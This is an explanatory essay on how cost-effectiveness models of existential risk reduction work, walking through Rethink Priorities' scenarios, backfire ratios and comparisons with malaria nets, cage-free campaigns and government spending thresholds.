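# Why cost-effectiveness models favour existential risk reduction, and which assumptions drive the result

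## What does a cost-effectiveness model of existential risk reduction calculate?

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A cost-effectiveness model of existential risk reduction estimates how much good a donor or government does by spending a given sum on lowering such a risk. Donors want to compare this estimate with those for other causes, such as malaria nets or better conditions on chicken farms.

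Economists and philosophers have built these models for about two decades. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) credits the more formal numerical work to Matheny, who studied the risk of asteroid impacts in 2007. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports Matheny's finding that an asteroid deflection system would save a year of human life for about $2.50. Its own estimates for biological risks range from $0.12 to $1,600 per year of life.

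The low prices rest on what Alexandrie and Eden, who dispute it, call the long-run argument for extinction risk mitigation. Extinction would remove every future generation, so anyone who cares equally about present and future people should put preventing it first. In 2023 Rethink Priorities began testing that conclusion in a series of reports, starting with *Causes and uncertainty*. It examined whether ranking causes by expected value robustly favours existential risk reduction over global health and animal welfare, and how the ranking changes under other rules. The organisation has stayed doubtful. When it announced a fund that splits donations across causes, it described itself as "highly skeptical" that any one cause is clearly superior. It still runs the fund and last revised the allocation in May 2026.

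### Terms and units

Most of the models count only extinction, so they leave out futures in which humanity survives with its prospects permanently ruined. Millett and Snyder-Beattie define existential risk as the total extinction of humanity, and Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, points out that earlier modellers wrote "existential" where their equations described extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is *premature* extinction. A project can therefore only prolong humanity's survival, and the modeller has to estimate by how long.

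The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 years of life has an expected value of 100 years, the same as saving 100 years for certain. Someone who ranks options only by expected value, regardless of how widely the outcomes are spread, is risk-neutral. A proportionally larger benefit can always offset a lower probability, so the option with the highest expected value may be one that will almost certainly fail.

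The models measure benefits in units of time. A life-year is one year of life for one person. A QALY (quality-adjusted life-year) is a life-year adjusted for the person's health during that year. A DALY (disability-adjusted life-year) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, so a good project averts DALYs. Rethink Priorities explained in a talk on the series that when people who compare charities speak of "one DALY for $1,000", they mean that $1,000 does as much good as giving someone one more year of life. The models mostly treat a life-year saved, a QALY gained and a DALY averted as the same thing.

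The usual benchmark is a global health charity with a well-studied record. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, who wrote the part of the 2023 series that counts only the next few generations, used the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. She estimated that it averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000, or about $52 per DALY. The highest cost in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range, $1,600 per life-year, is poor value by comparison, even though their calculation counts future people over more than a million years.

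Changes in risk tend to be tiny, and modellers often state them in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001. An absolute reduction subtracts a fixed amount from a risk, while a relative reduction removes a fraction of it. The size of a relative reduction in basis points therefore depends on the starting risk. A relative reduction of 1% lowers a 10% risk by 10 basis points, but lowers a 0.1% risk by only a tenth of a basis point.

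Some models express the reduction in risk in absolute terms, and others in relative terms. Duffy uses absolute reductions, in basis points per $1 billion. Muñoz Morán uses relative ones, so a project that removes a fraction f of a risk r leaves a risk of r′ = (1 − f) × r. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* also uses a relative reduction, and a very large one, of half of all non-natural risk over 100 years. The absolute reduction is the fraction multiplied by the risk (d = f × r), so a relative figure is usable only with an estimate of the risk itself. Both numbers must also cover the same timespan, because the risk in one year or one century (period risk) differs from the risk over a whole span (cumulative risk). Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists a focus on cumulative risk among the field's errors.

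### The formula

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used about as simple a formula as the subject allows:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

Here C is the cost, N the number of catastrophes expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk that the money removes. In the most favourable case, C is $250 billion, roughly the price of keeping health systems everywhere up to international standards for a century. This is assumed to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from disease, so R is 0.01. N is 0.02, because the median participant in an informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would end humanity before 2100. L is 10^16 life-years, or ten billion people for somewhat over a million years. The resulting cost is 12.5 cents per life-year, although the absolute reduction in risk, N × R, is only 0.02 percentage points.

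Nothing in that formula separates a project that reliably removes a little risk from one that usually does nothing, or one that sometimes makes matters worse. Later modellers wanted the distinction. In the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool that Rethink Priorities released as part of the series, a simulated project can fail and score zero, or backfire and score below zero. Duffy's inputs allow for the same possibilities, and with a value and a cost added they give a more general formula. It needs six quantities:

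- p, the probability of effect: the chance that the project changes the level of risk at all, in either direction
- q, the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good
- d, the absolute reduction in risk if the effect is good
- b, the backfire ratio: the size of the increase in risk if the project backfires, divided by d
- V, the value lost in a catastrophe
- C, the cost of the project

With probability 1 − p, nothing changes. With probability p × q the risk falls by d, and a fall of d in the chance of losing V is worth d × V. With probability p × (1 − q) the project backfires, the risk rises by b × d, and the expected loss is b × d × V. Adding these up and dividing by the cost gives:

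**expected benefit per dollar = p × d × [q − (1 − q) × b] × V / C**

Duffy states d per $1 billion, so in her model d is already divided by cost. This assumes that each additional dollar removes as much risk as the last.

V packs the most into one letter. Muñoz Morán shows what is inside. In each year t humanity either goes extinct, with probability r_t, and no further value arises, or it survives and adds that year's value, v_t. The value of year t counts only if humanity gets through every year up to and including t, so the expected value of the future is the sum, over all years, of

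(1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_t) × v_t

The value of a project is this sum with the project minus the same sum without it. If the project lowers the risk by d in the first year only, the difference is exactly d × V, where V is the expected value of the future given that humanity survives that year. Muñoz Morán values the year 2023 at 6.8 billion QALYs, based on about 8 billion people at an average of 0.85 QALYs each. The rest of V depends on how many years the modeller includes and how v_t and r_t change over time.

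### A small example

In an example with invented numbers, a project costs $100 million. It has a 50% chance of affecting the risk of extinction (p = 0.5), and any effect has an 80% chance of being good (q = 0.8). A good effect lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points (d = 0.00001). The example sets the harm from a bad effect at zero (b = 0) and counts only the next century, with ten billion people alive throughout, so V is one trillion life-years.

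The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.00001 × 0.8 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 4 million life-years. Dividing this by the cost gives 40 life-years per $1,000, about twice Duffy's figure for bed nets.

If humanity instead lasts a million years at the same population of ten billion, V rises to 10^16 and the result rises to 400,000 life-years per $1,000, some 20,000 times the figure for bed nets. The project's chance of preventing an extinction is still 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.00001, or one in 250,000, so the $100 million almost certainly prevents nothing. The result is large because the model multiplies this very small chance by an enormous V, which is an assumption about the future.

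### Which assumptions can change what

We can avoid a lot of argument by sorting the inputs according to whether they can change the sign of the result, its scale, or the ranking of causes.

Only q, b and the sign of V can turn a good project into a harmful one. If a project is as likely to backfire as to succeed (q = 0.5) and the effects are of equal size (b = 1), the term in square brackets is zero, and so is the project's expected value, however large the future population. If b is 1.5 instead, the term is −0.25, and a larger future population makes the project worse. In general, the term is positive only when q is greater than (1 − q) × b. Muñoz Morán's version represents harmful projects with a negative f. His example is a project that makes nuclear war more likely by adding to political instability, though he confines his report to projects that do no harm. V could also be negative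 if the future held more suffering than happiness, in which case preventing extinction would be harmful under the model. Using an average of 0.85 QALYs per person per year assumes that V is positive.

The probability of effect, the size of the reduction and the size of V set the scale. Double any one of them and the result doubles. They are far from equally uncertain, however. Duffy's values for p are 0.2 and 0.9, which differ by a factor of 4.5. V differed by a factor of 10,000 between the two versions of the example above, and neither version included a single settlement in space. So a dispute about p will rarely settle much if the two sides have different futures in mind. (The bracket affects the scale too, but if b is zero or more it can never exceed 1.)

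A cost-effectiveness estimate helps set priorities only when it is compared with estimates for other uses of the money. If p in the century-long version of the example were an eighth instead of a half, the project would yield 10 life-years per $1,000 and rank below bed nets. Whether a project is better value can also depend on which alternative it is compared with. In one set of estimates, Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year and use a low estimate of the risk, extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks. Reducing extinction risk then costs between $190,000 and $500,000 per life-year. That is much better value than the same health spending as a defence against small biological attacks, which costs $25 million or more per life-year, but worse value than ordinary medical care in rich countries, where $100,000 per life-year is a common ceiling.

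A different decision rule can also change the ranking of causes, even if every input stays the same. Because of those 249,999 cases, a donor who strongly dislikes spending money to no effect may rank a project with a positive expected value below doing nothing. Contractualism, a moral theory on which people must be able to justify their actions to those affected, does not add up expected benefits at all. *Causes and uncertainty* reports that it favours the surest global health programmes even where other work has a higher expected value. The model behind Rethink Priorities' 2026 fund calculates each fund's impact under eight attitudes to risk.

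This sorting relies on multiplying the averages of the inputs, which gives the right answer only if the inputs are independent, meaning that learning one would not change your estimate of the others. Imagine two equally likely worlds, with b = 1 in both. In one, the future is worth 100 units and q is 0.4, so the bracket is −0.2. In the other, the future is worth 1 unit and q is 0.8, so the bracket is 0.6. The average bracket is 0.2 and the average future is worth 50.5 units, so multiplying the averages gives 10.1. The correct average is (−20 + 0.6) / 2, or −9.7. The size of the future affects the sign here because the project tends to backfire in the world where the future is worth more.

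The cross-cause tool also draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities, which built the tool, warns that the expected value of the work might be massively negative if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space. The team has no particular reason to believe in that link, but it considers such correlations under-explored.

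## Does existential risk reduction win if only the next few generations count?

In a report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy gets around the uncertainty about V, the value lost in a catastrophe, by leaving out the distant future. She does this to test what she calls the "common-sense case" for spending on existential risk. People who make this case say the cause should come first for anyone who cares about the next few generations as much as about people alive now, and who thinks money can lower the risk of a catastrophe in their lifetimes. They say belief in space settlement or digital minds isn't necessary.

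Duffy gives equal weight to everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years. She based those limits on when her own descendants would probably be alive. She was in her early twenties, so any grandchildren would be born in about 40 years and live for another 80, which makes 120. Great-great-grandchildren would be born in about 100 years and live until year 180. She assumes that population and quality of life stay at today's level or slightly above it. Her estimate of the value of humanity's survival excludes people who live after that period and all animals.

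### Twelve hypothetical projects

Duffy describes twelve projects, each costing $100 million, which differ in four inputs of the general formula: the probability of effect (p), the chance that an effect is good (q), the backfire ratio (b) and the reduction in risk after a success (d). The reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole period. Five of the twelve cover the range:

| Scenario | p | q | b | d, basis points per $1 billion | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Duffy's label | Life-years per $1,000 |
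|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1–1.0 | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | extremely plausible and conservative | 13 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | plausible but less conservative | 188 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 7.2 | possible yet not conservative | 844 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1–1.0 | 50–150 | 6.9 | possible yet not conservative | 806 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 500–1,000 | 567 | implausible | 67,125 |

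The expected reduction is p × [q − (1 − q) × b] × d. In scenario 7, with b at 0.35 (the middle of its range), the bracketed term is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.865. Multiplying by p gives 0.78, so the project delivers on average 78% of what a certain success would. If a success removes about 9.2 basis points per $1 billion, the expected reduction is 7.2, as in the table. Scenario 9 has nearly the same expected reduction, although it delivers only about 7% of what a certain success would. The project usually does nothing, and often backfires when it does have an effect, but a success removes about ten times as much risk as in scenario 7.

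The labels come from a points system. A high p, a high q and a low backfire ratio each add one point to a scenario's total, and a larger d adds one, two, four or eight points, depending on the range. Scenarios with no more than one point are "extremely plausible", and those with six or more are "implausible". The system is rough, and it is lenient towards scenario 9. Hayley Clatterbuck, a colleague of Duffy's, reports in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) that surveyed existential risk researchers typically think an effective project removes 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. A success in scenario 9 removes at least five times the top of that range, but the scenario still counts as "possible" because its other assumptions are modest.

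Duffy is more sceptical of scenario 11, in which a $1 billion project has an 81% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by 5 to 10 percentage points. She thinks it very unlikely that anyone will soon find such a project.

### From basis points to life-years

The table also shows how many life-years are at stake. Scenario 11 yields 67,125 life-years per $1,000, or about 67 billion per $1 billion, and it does so by lowering the risk by 567 basis points, or 0.0567. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

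67.1 billion / 0.0567 = 1.18 trillion life-years

That is roughly eight billion people for 150 years, the middle of Duffy's period. One basis point of 1.18 trillion is 118 million life-years, so a project that removes one basis point per $1 billion yields 118 life-years per $1,000. The Against Malaria Foundation, at 19.1, sets the break-even:

19.1 / 118 = 0.16 basis points per $1 billion

Eight of the twelve scenarios fit this conversion closely, with between 115 and 121 life-years per $1,000 for each expected basis point. In scenario 1, a reduction of 0.2 basis points should yield about 24 life-years per $1,000, or 18 if the unrounded figure is the 0.15 that Duffy mentions in her text, but her result is 13. The gap probably comes from random variation in the simulation, so it isn't very meaningful whether scenario 1 comes out just above or just below bed nets.

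A larger reason to treat 0.16 as approximate is that using the full 1.18 trillion life-years implies that a catastrophe wipes out the value of the whole period, whenever it happens. A catastrophe in year 100 would leave the first 100 years intact. If catastrophes are equally likely in every year, the average loss is about half as large and the break-even doubles to about 0.32. Duffy lists the timing of risk reductions among the things her model leaves out.

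### Malaria nets

Duffy calls two causes "cost-competitive" when neither is ten or more times as cost-effective as the other, because she argues that her inputs are too uncertain for finer distinctions. By that standard, the first three scenarios, which remove between 0.15 and 0.8 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion, are cost-competitive with bed nets. The threshold for a clear win is 1.5 basis points. Scenarios 4 and 5 are almost exactly at that threshold, with 188 and 200 life-years per $1,000. Scenarios 6 to 9 yield about 20 to 44 times as many life-years per dollar as nets.

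These ratios are very small compared with those from the long-run versions of the models. The invented project beat bed nets by a factor of 20,000 when the future lasted a million years. Duffy's best "possible" project beats them by a factor of only 44, even though it is far more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Clatterbuck concludes that the two causes "look on roughly a par" under some plausible assumptions, and that existential risk work is only two orders of magnitude better even under the most favourable ones. This is true of scenarios 10 and 12, where it is roughly 450 and 330 times as good as nets, but in scenario 11 it is about 3,500 times as good. Existential risk work can therefore still come out astronomically better over 180 years, but this requires an extreme assumption about how much risk $1 billion can remove, rather than one about the future, as in the long-run models.

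Duffy's ten-to-one margin reflects doubt about the estimates. If they are right, a project rated ten times as good as bed nets does ten times as much good, even if the two are called "competitive". A strictly risk-neutral donor who trusted her averages would therefore fund scenario 3 (88 life-years per $1,000) over nets, and scenario 3 is one of the less generous scenarios. For such a donor, counting only a few generations is enough to make existential risk reduction a reasonable choice, provided that it removes roughly half a basis point of risk or more per $1 billion.

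### Chickens and shrimp

Bed nets are easier for existential risk reduction to beat than the three animal projects Duffy also models. The first is cage-free campaigns, in which activists press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The second stuns farmed shrimp before slaughter so that they don't die slowly in ice slurry. The third, which is hypothetical, would reduce harmful ammonia in the water of shrimp farms.

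Comparing these with human life-years requires a *welfare range*, an estimate of how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be relative to a human's. Duffy uses two sets. The higher set draws on earlier work by Rethink Priorities and gives hens an average of 0.29 and shrimp 0.44, if they are sentient at all. She puts the probability of that near 90% for hens and at 40% for shrimp. (The shrimp average looks odd beside the hen's, but the range behind it runs from 0.01 all the way to 2.) The lower set gives hens 0.01 to 0.04 and shrimp 0.001 to 0.01, with the same probabilities of sentience. These are the results per $1,000, in human-equivalent years:

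| Project | Higher welfare ranges | Lower welfare ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,132 | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |

With the higher set, cage-free campaigns beat all nine of the existential risk projects that Duffy thinks are at least possible. Of the remaining scenarios, only scenario 11 is more than ten times as good as the campaigns. With the lower set, the campaigns beat only scenarios 1 and 2, but only scenarios 7 and 9 of the nine are more than ten times as good. Clatterbuck explains that a campaign affects so many chickens that its total benefit starts to approach what people expect from existential risk work.

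Because the result for hens is proportional to their welfare range, we can calculate the welfare range at which the ranking changes. Cage-free campaigns match scenario 7 when the average welfare range of a sentient hen is about 0.22, scenario 4 when it is about 0.05, and bed nets when it is about 0.005. Someone who thinks a hen can suffer a twentieth as intensely as a person should therefore be indifferent between chicken campaigns and a fairly good existential risk project. I doubt many people could say confidently whether the true figure is above or below a twentieth.

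A longer future would reverse the ranking again. Scenario 7 would match cage-free campaigns at the higher welfare range if the period were about 200 years instead of 150. Scenario 4 would need about 900 years and scenario 1 about 13,000, generously assuming that population stays constant and nothing else ends humanity first. Duffy found a similar pattern with two other projects in a companion report, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*. Existential risk projects were comparable with cage-free campaigns when their effects lasted 100 to 1,000 years, and between five and about a hundred times better than the best animal projects when their effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years.

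The comparison with animals is also inconsistent. Duffy counts hens' suffering when she values a cage-free campaign but ignores it when she values humanity's survival, although people who survive will go on farming hens. One reader of her report estimated that the suffering of farmed animals worldwide amounts to 4.64 times the happiness of all humans. If that were right and farming continued on the same scale, the next 150 years would have negative value, and every project in the first table would do harm on average.

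The estimate is only as reliable as the welfare ranges behind it, and wild animals complicate it further. Gregory Lewis faced a similar objection to his own model in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He replied that farming plausibly reduces the total number of animals, because it destroys wild habitat. If wild lives are mostly bad, human extinction might mean another 100 million years of wild suffering with nobody to reduce it. He conceded that even the sign of such estimates is fragile. But a donor who gives animals the higher welfare ranges can't ignore wild animals, because those same ranges put chicken campaigns on top.

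### Assumptions that favour each side

Duffy is open about where she has been generous. She names three assumptions that favour existential risk work:

- Every project does good on average.
- A backfire raises the risk by no more than a success would lower it, and usually by less.
- A $100 million project has a fairly high chance of changing the risk at all, even in the conservative scenarios.

The first of these rules out a harmful project from the start, so her results show how good existential risk work is if it is good, but can't be evidence that it is. The third, a 20% chance that $100 million shifts the probability of human extinction in either direction, may be the most generous.

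She makes about as many assumptions that favour global health and animal welfare. She assumes that spending on either carries little risk of harm, and that $100 million of it certainly achieves something (for animals, if they are sentient). The higher welfare ranges depend on hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes. She also assumes that cage-free campaigns have not lost much more than 20% to 60% of their cost-effectiveness in recent years. Some of these assumptions help more than others. Bed nets have a long record, so it is fair to call some effect nearly certain. Rejecting hedonism, however, could greatly change the result for the cage-free campaigns.

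For every cause, Duffy counts only direct effects and assumes constant returns, though she thinks returns probably change at different rates in different causes. The same reader who compared farmed animals with humans gave an example of an indirect effect: people saved by bed nets go on to eat meat, and the animals' suffering lowers the value of the best global health charities by about 9%, which is small compared with a ten-to-one margin.

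These results all assume that donors are risk-neutral. If donors are even slightly averse to having no effect or causing harm, every scenario with a 45% chance of a bad effect becomes a net loss.

### Counting only people alive today

Duffy still gives full weight to people who do not exist yet, such as her hypothetical great-great-grandchildren. Some philosophers would object because they hold a *person-affecting* view, on which an action is good to the extent that it benefits people who exist anyway, and creating happy people adds little or nothing. This view removes most of the usual case for preventing extinction, but preventing it would still spare eight billion people an early death.

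Lewis estimated how much spending those deaths alone would justify. He started with 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly, or 0.0001 a year. He borrowed Millett and Snyder-Beattie's idea that spending $1 billion a year removes 1% of the risk, which lowers that year's risk from 0.0001 to 0.000099. When he replaced single numbers with ranges, the average reduction in risk was about 0.0000013 and the average benefit was about 330,000 life-years. The mean cost was $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

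Those last figures seem inconsistent. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, a third of the stated mean. Lewis probably averaged the cost per life-year over many random draws instead of dividing the cost by the average benefit. Suppose $1 million has an even chance of saving 100 or 900 life-years. The cost per life-year is then either $10,000 or $1,111, which averages about $5,600. But the project saves 500 life-years on average, at $2,000 each. A donor who ranks projects by expected value needs the cost divided by the average benefit, so Lewis's model is about three times as favourable to existential risk reduction as his headline figure suggests.

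Even at $3,000, reducing existential risk is far less cost-effective than bed nets at $52. Lewis concludes that it is unlikely to be the best buy for someone with a person-affecting view, but that it compares well with what rich countries pay for ordinary health care. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already reached similar figures by discounting the future at 5%. Using the survey-based estimate of the risk, they estimate a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, in a passage that Elizabeth Barnes quotes in reply to Lewis. Lewis took his effect size from them, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

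The choice of whom to count explains only part of the gap between Lewis and Duffy. Leaving out future people cuts the stakes about fivefold, from 1.18 trillion to 247 billion life-years, and raises the risk reduction needed to match bed nets from 0.16 to 0.77 basis points per $1 billion. Scenario 4 would still do about twice as much good as nets. Lewis's project reduces risk by only 0.013 basis points per $1 billion, less than a tenth of the reduction in scenario 1 and about a hundredth of that in scenario 4. Lewis writes that his main disagreement with people who are much more optimistic than he is concerns facts, not population ethics.

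Other estimates for people alive now support Lewis's conclusion. Replying to him, one modeller described a calculation from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. It put 245 billion QALYs at stake, almost exactly Lewis's figure, but assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years, at £50,000 a year each, would lower the risk by a full percentage point. That would save 2.45 billion QALYs for £5 billion, or about £2 per QALY. In hindsight, the modeller thought the true cost was at least ten to a hundred times higher. The two models counted the same people, but their estimates of what the money would achieve differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

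Eli Lifland's figures fall between these two. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, he considers a proposed fund that would aim to lower existential risk by one basis point for $100 million to $1 billion. With eight billion people alive, one basis point is 800,000 expected lives, at $125 to $1,250 each. For AI risk he starts from a total risk of 10% and supposes that $100 million a year for 30 years removes a hundredth of it:

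$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life

Lifland's source doesn't make clear whether the 1% reduction in risk is relative or absolute. He treats it as relative. If it were an absolute reduction of one percentage point, the cost per life saved would be a tenth as high. For biological risks he uses about $1,000 per life, partly because the work would also prevent deaths in smaller pandemics.

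These prices are far below those of malaria nets, which cost several thousand dollars per life saved. Lifland nevertheless concludes that existential risk work is only about as cost-effective as global health and animal work if future people don't count. The gap with nets is much smaller per life-year, because nets mostly save children, who have more years to lose. By Lewis's figures, a person of average age has 32.5 years left, so $125 to $1,250 per life is about $4 to $38 per life-year, against $52 for nets.

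Lifland finds the same rough equality with work on large catastrophes that fall short of extinction, such as nuclear war. One would expect this with a short horizon. In the long-run models, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity matters very little compared with one that kills everybody, because the survivors can rebuild. If only the living count, the smaller disaster matters about a tenth as much, and it may well be more than ten times as likely. So a donor with a short horizon has good reason to work against catastrophes but much less reason to single out extinction.

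Person-affecting views also differ in whom they count. Someone who cares only about people alive today should care less about risks that lie decades ahead, since many of those people will have died by then. Lewis points out that the risk is plausibly lower now than it will be later, which further weakens the case for reducing it on this view. A broader version counts anyone who will be alive when the catastrophe happens. Carl Shulman objected that almost any action changes who will be conceived, so the broader version has to be about the number of people rather than particular individuals, which brings it close to Duffy's way of counting.

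### What a government should pay

Donors have to compare risk reduction with other uses of their money, and $52 per life-year is hard to beat. Governments of rich countries routinely pay a thousand times more per life-year. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2025) argue that this willingness to pay is enough to justify much more government spending on catastrophic risk. Many of the available measures pass a standard cost-benefit test, given plausible estimates of the risks and of what it costs to reduce them.

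They prefer this to an argument from the far future, which they think is a poor basis for policy for two reasons. First, many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Second, a government that accepted the argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

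By my own rough calculation, a government can justify spending on even a very small reduction in extinction risk. If a rich country has 4% of the world's people, its living citizens would lose about 10 billion life-years to extinction, using Lewis's average of 32.5 years each. At $100,000 per life-year, the common ceiling for medical care, that loss comes to $1 quadrillion, so removing one basis point of extinction risk is worth $100 billion. Spending $1 billion therefore breaks even if it removes a hundredth of a basis point. This threshold is a sixteenth of Duffy's break-even with bed nets, although it leaves out 96% of humanity and everyone unborn. Even Lewis's cautious project, at 0.013 basis points, just exceeds it.

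Actual spending has been far below what such tests allow. In the same reply to Lewis, Barnes quotes an earlier calculation that the usual valuations of a life would justify spending $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity expected to die out within a generation. The United States was spending $4 million a year on detecting asteroids.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* summarises two economic studies of similar questions about AI. Jones (2024) recommends great care in adopting AI unless it leads to innovations that substantially lengthen human lives, which would matter a good deal to people alive today. Growiec and Prettner (2025) tried a range of scenarios and concluded that the world should invest a significant part of its income in preventing extinction by AI. They estimate that about $50 million was spent on catastrophic AI risk in 2020,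 half the cost of one of Duffy's projects.

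## Why do the models give a positive result?

Every comparison so far, whether with bed nets, hens or hospital care, has taken for granted that money spent on existential risk does good on average. Two assumptions produce that result. One is that projects that backfire don't do much more harm than successful ones do good. The other is that it is good for humanity to survive. If just one of them is wrong, the sign of the estimate changes, and a larger future population then makes the project worse. (If both are wrong, the sign changes twice, and the project does good by accidentally bringing a bad future to an end. Few donors will find that reassuring.)

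### The break-even backfire ratio

In the general formula, a project does good on average only if q − (1 − q) × b is positive, where q is the chance that an effect is good and b is the size of a backfire relative to a success. Setting that term to zero and solving for b gives the break-even ratio:

**b\* = q / (1 − q)**

The break-even ratio is the odds that an effect is good, q / (1 − q). If q is 0.55, the ratio is 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. If q is 0.9, it is 9, so backfires could be up to nine times as large as successes before the project did harm on average.

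Rethink Priorities gives an example with lives instead of risks in its companion report on risk aversion. An option has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of causing the deaths of 1,800. If the option has an effect, the chance that it is good is three in four, so the break-even ratio of deaths caused to lives saved is 3. The actual ratio is 1.5, and the option saves 36 − 18 = 18 lives on average. That benefit would vanish if the possible deaths doubled to 3,600, or if their probability doubled to 2%. An error of one percentage point is easy to make when the probabilities are guesses.

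Duffy uses backfire ratios of 0.1 to 1.0 in four of her twelve scenarios and 0.1 to 0.6 in the other eight. Her lowest value for q is 0.55, which gives a break-even ratio of 1.22. All her backfire ratios are below that, so her inputs guarantee a positive result in all twelve scenarios.

It is less clear whether those ranges are hard limits. Duffy writes that a backfire can raise the risk only by a fraction of what a success would remove, which suggests they are. Scenarios 7 and 8 differ only in q (0.9 and 0.55), and their expected reductions of 7.2 and 3.5 basis points per $1 billion are consistent only if b averages about 0.28, somewhat below the middle of its range. For the wider range, scenario 9 implies an average of about 0.4. The values therefore cluster towards the low end, as they would in a skewed distribution with 90% of its values inside the stated range. A firm ceiling at 1.0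 would hardly change the averages. Without one, about 3% of the draws in scenario 1 would exceed the break-even ratio, but the expected result would still be positive because its sign depends on the average, which stays well below that ratio.

Low ratios are defensible because the people who run a project are trying to lower the risk and will usually change course if they notice that they are raising it. Other people will also try to undo the damage. But when the baseline risk is low, there is far more room to raise it than to lower it. If the risk of extinction this century is 1%, a project can lower it by at most one percentage point but could in principle raise it by 99. At a baseline of 0.1%, the largest conceivable backfire is 999 times the largest conceivable success. These limits don't show how likely a large backfire is, but they do mean that a ceiling of 1.0 has to be justified by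 knowledge of the projects themselves.

### One large backfire in ten

It takes surprisingly little to change the sign in scenario 1, which Duffy labels "extremely plausible and conservative". The project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk, a success removes about 2 basis points per $1 billion, and b averages 0.4. The expected reduction is:

0.2 × 2 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 0.4) = 0.15 basis points per $1 billion

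Now suppose that one backfire in ten is ten times as large as a success, while the other nine still average 0.4. The average b rises to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.36, and the result turns negative:

0.2 × 2 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 1.36) = −0.025 basis points per $1 billion

Duffy's projects cost $100 million each, so the figures for a single project are a tenth of these. A success lowers the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, and a large backfire raises it by 0.02 percentage points. The chance of a large backfire is 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.1, or 0.9%, and a chance of 0.77% would cancel the whole benefit. It would probably be hard to tell a 0.5% chance of doing that much damage from a 0.9% chance.

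The project destroys only about 3 life-years per $1,000 over Duffy's 150 years, but about 25,000 if humanity lasts a million years with a population of ten billion.

Other combinations of q and b leave more room for error. The table shows what share of backfires would have to be ten or a hundred times as large as a success to cancel the benefit, if the remaining backfires still average the value in the second column.

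| Chance that an effect is good | Average backfire ratio | Break-even ratio | Share needed at 10 times a success | Share needed at 100 times a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12) | 0.4 | 1.22 | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.55 (scenarios 3, 5 and 8) | 0.28 | 1.22 | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.7 (AI project in the simulation tool) | 0.3 | 2.33 | 21% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 (scenarios 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11) | 0.28 | 9 | 90% | 8.7% |

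Confidence about the direction of a project's effect protects its expected benefit better than a low backfire ratio does. Scenarios 3 and 7 have the same average b and the same chance of an effect. But the chance of a backfire ten times as large as a success that would cancel the benefit is about 8% in scenario 7, compared with about 4% in scenario 3 and 0.77% in scenario 1. Scenario 1 is therefore conservative about how much good a project does, but its positive result is much easier to overturn than that of scenario 7, which Duffy calls "not conservative".

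### Backfires in the simulation tool

In each simulated run, Rethink Priorities' cross-cause tool randomly draws whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires. A simpler model might instead account for a 30% chance of failure by cutting the project's value by 30%. Many of the tool's runs score zero, because humanity survives the next few decades anyway or a catastrophe happens regardless. In some runs the project saves humanity and is credited with everything that follows, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

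One user has listed the default settings for a large project on AI misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals that their designers did not intend. In these settings, the project has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The term in brackets is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61. Bad effects would have to be almost eight times as large as the default before the project did harm on average.

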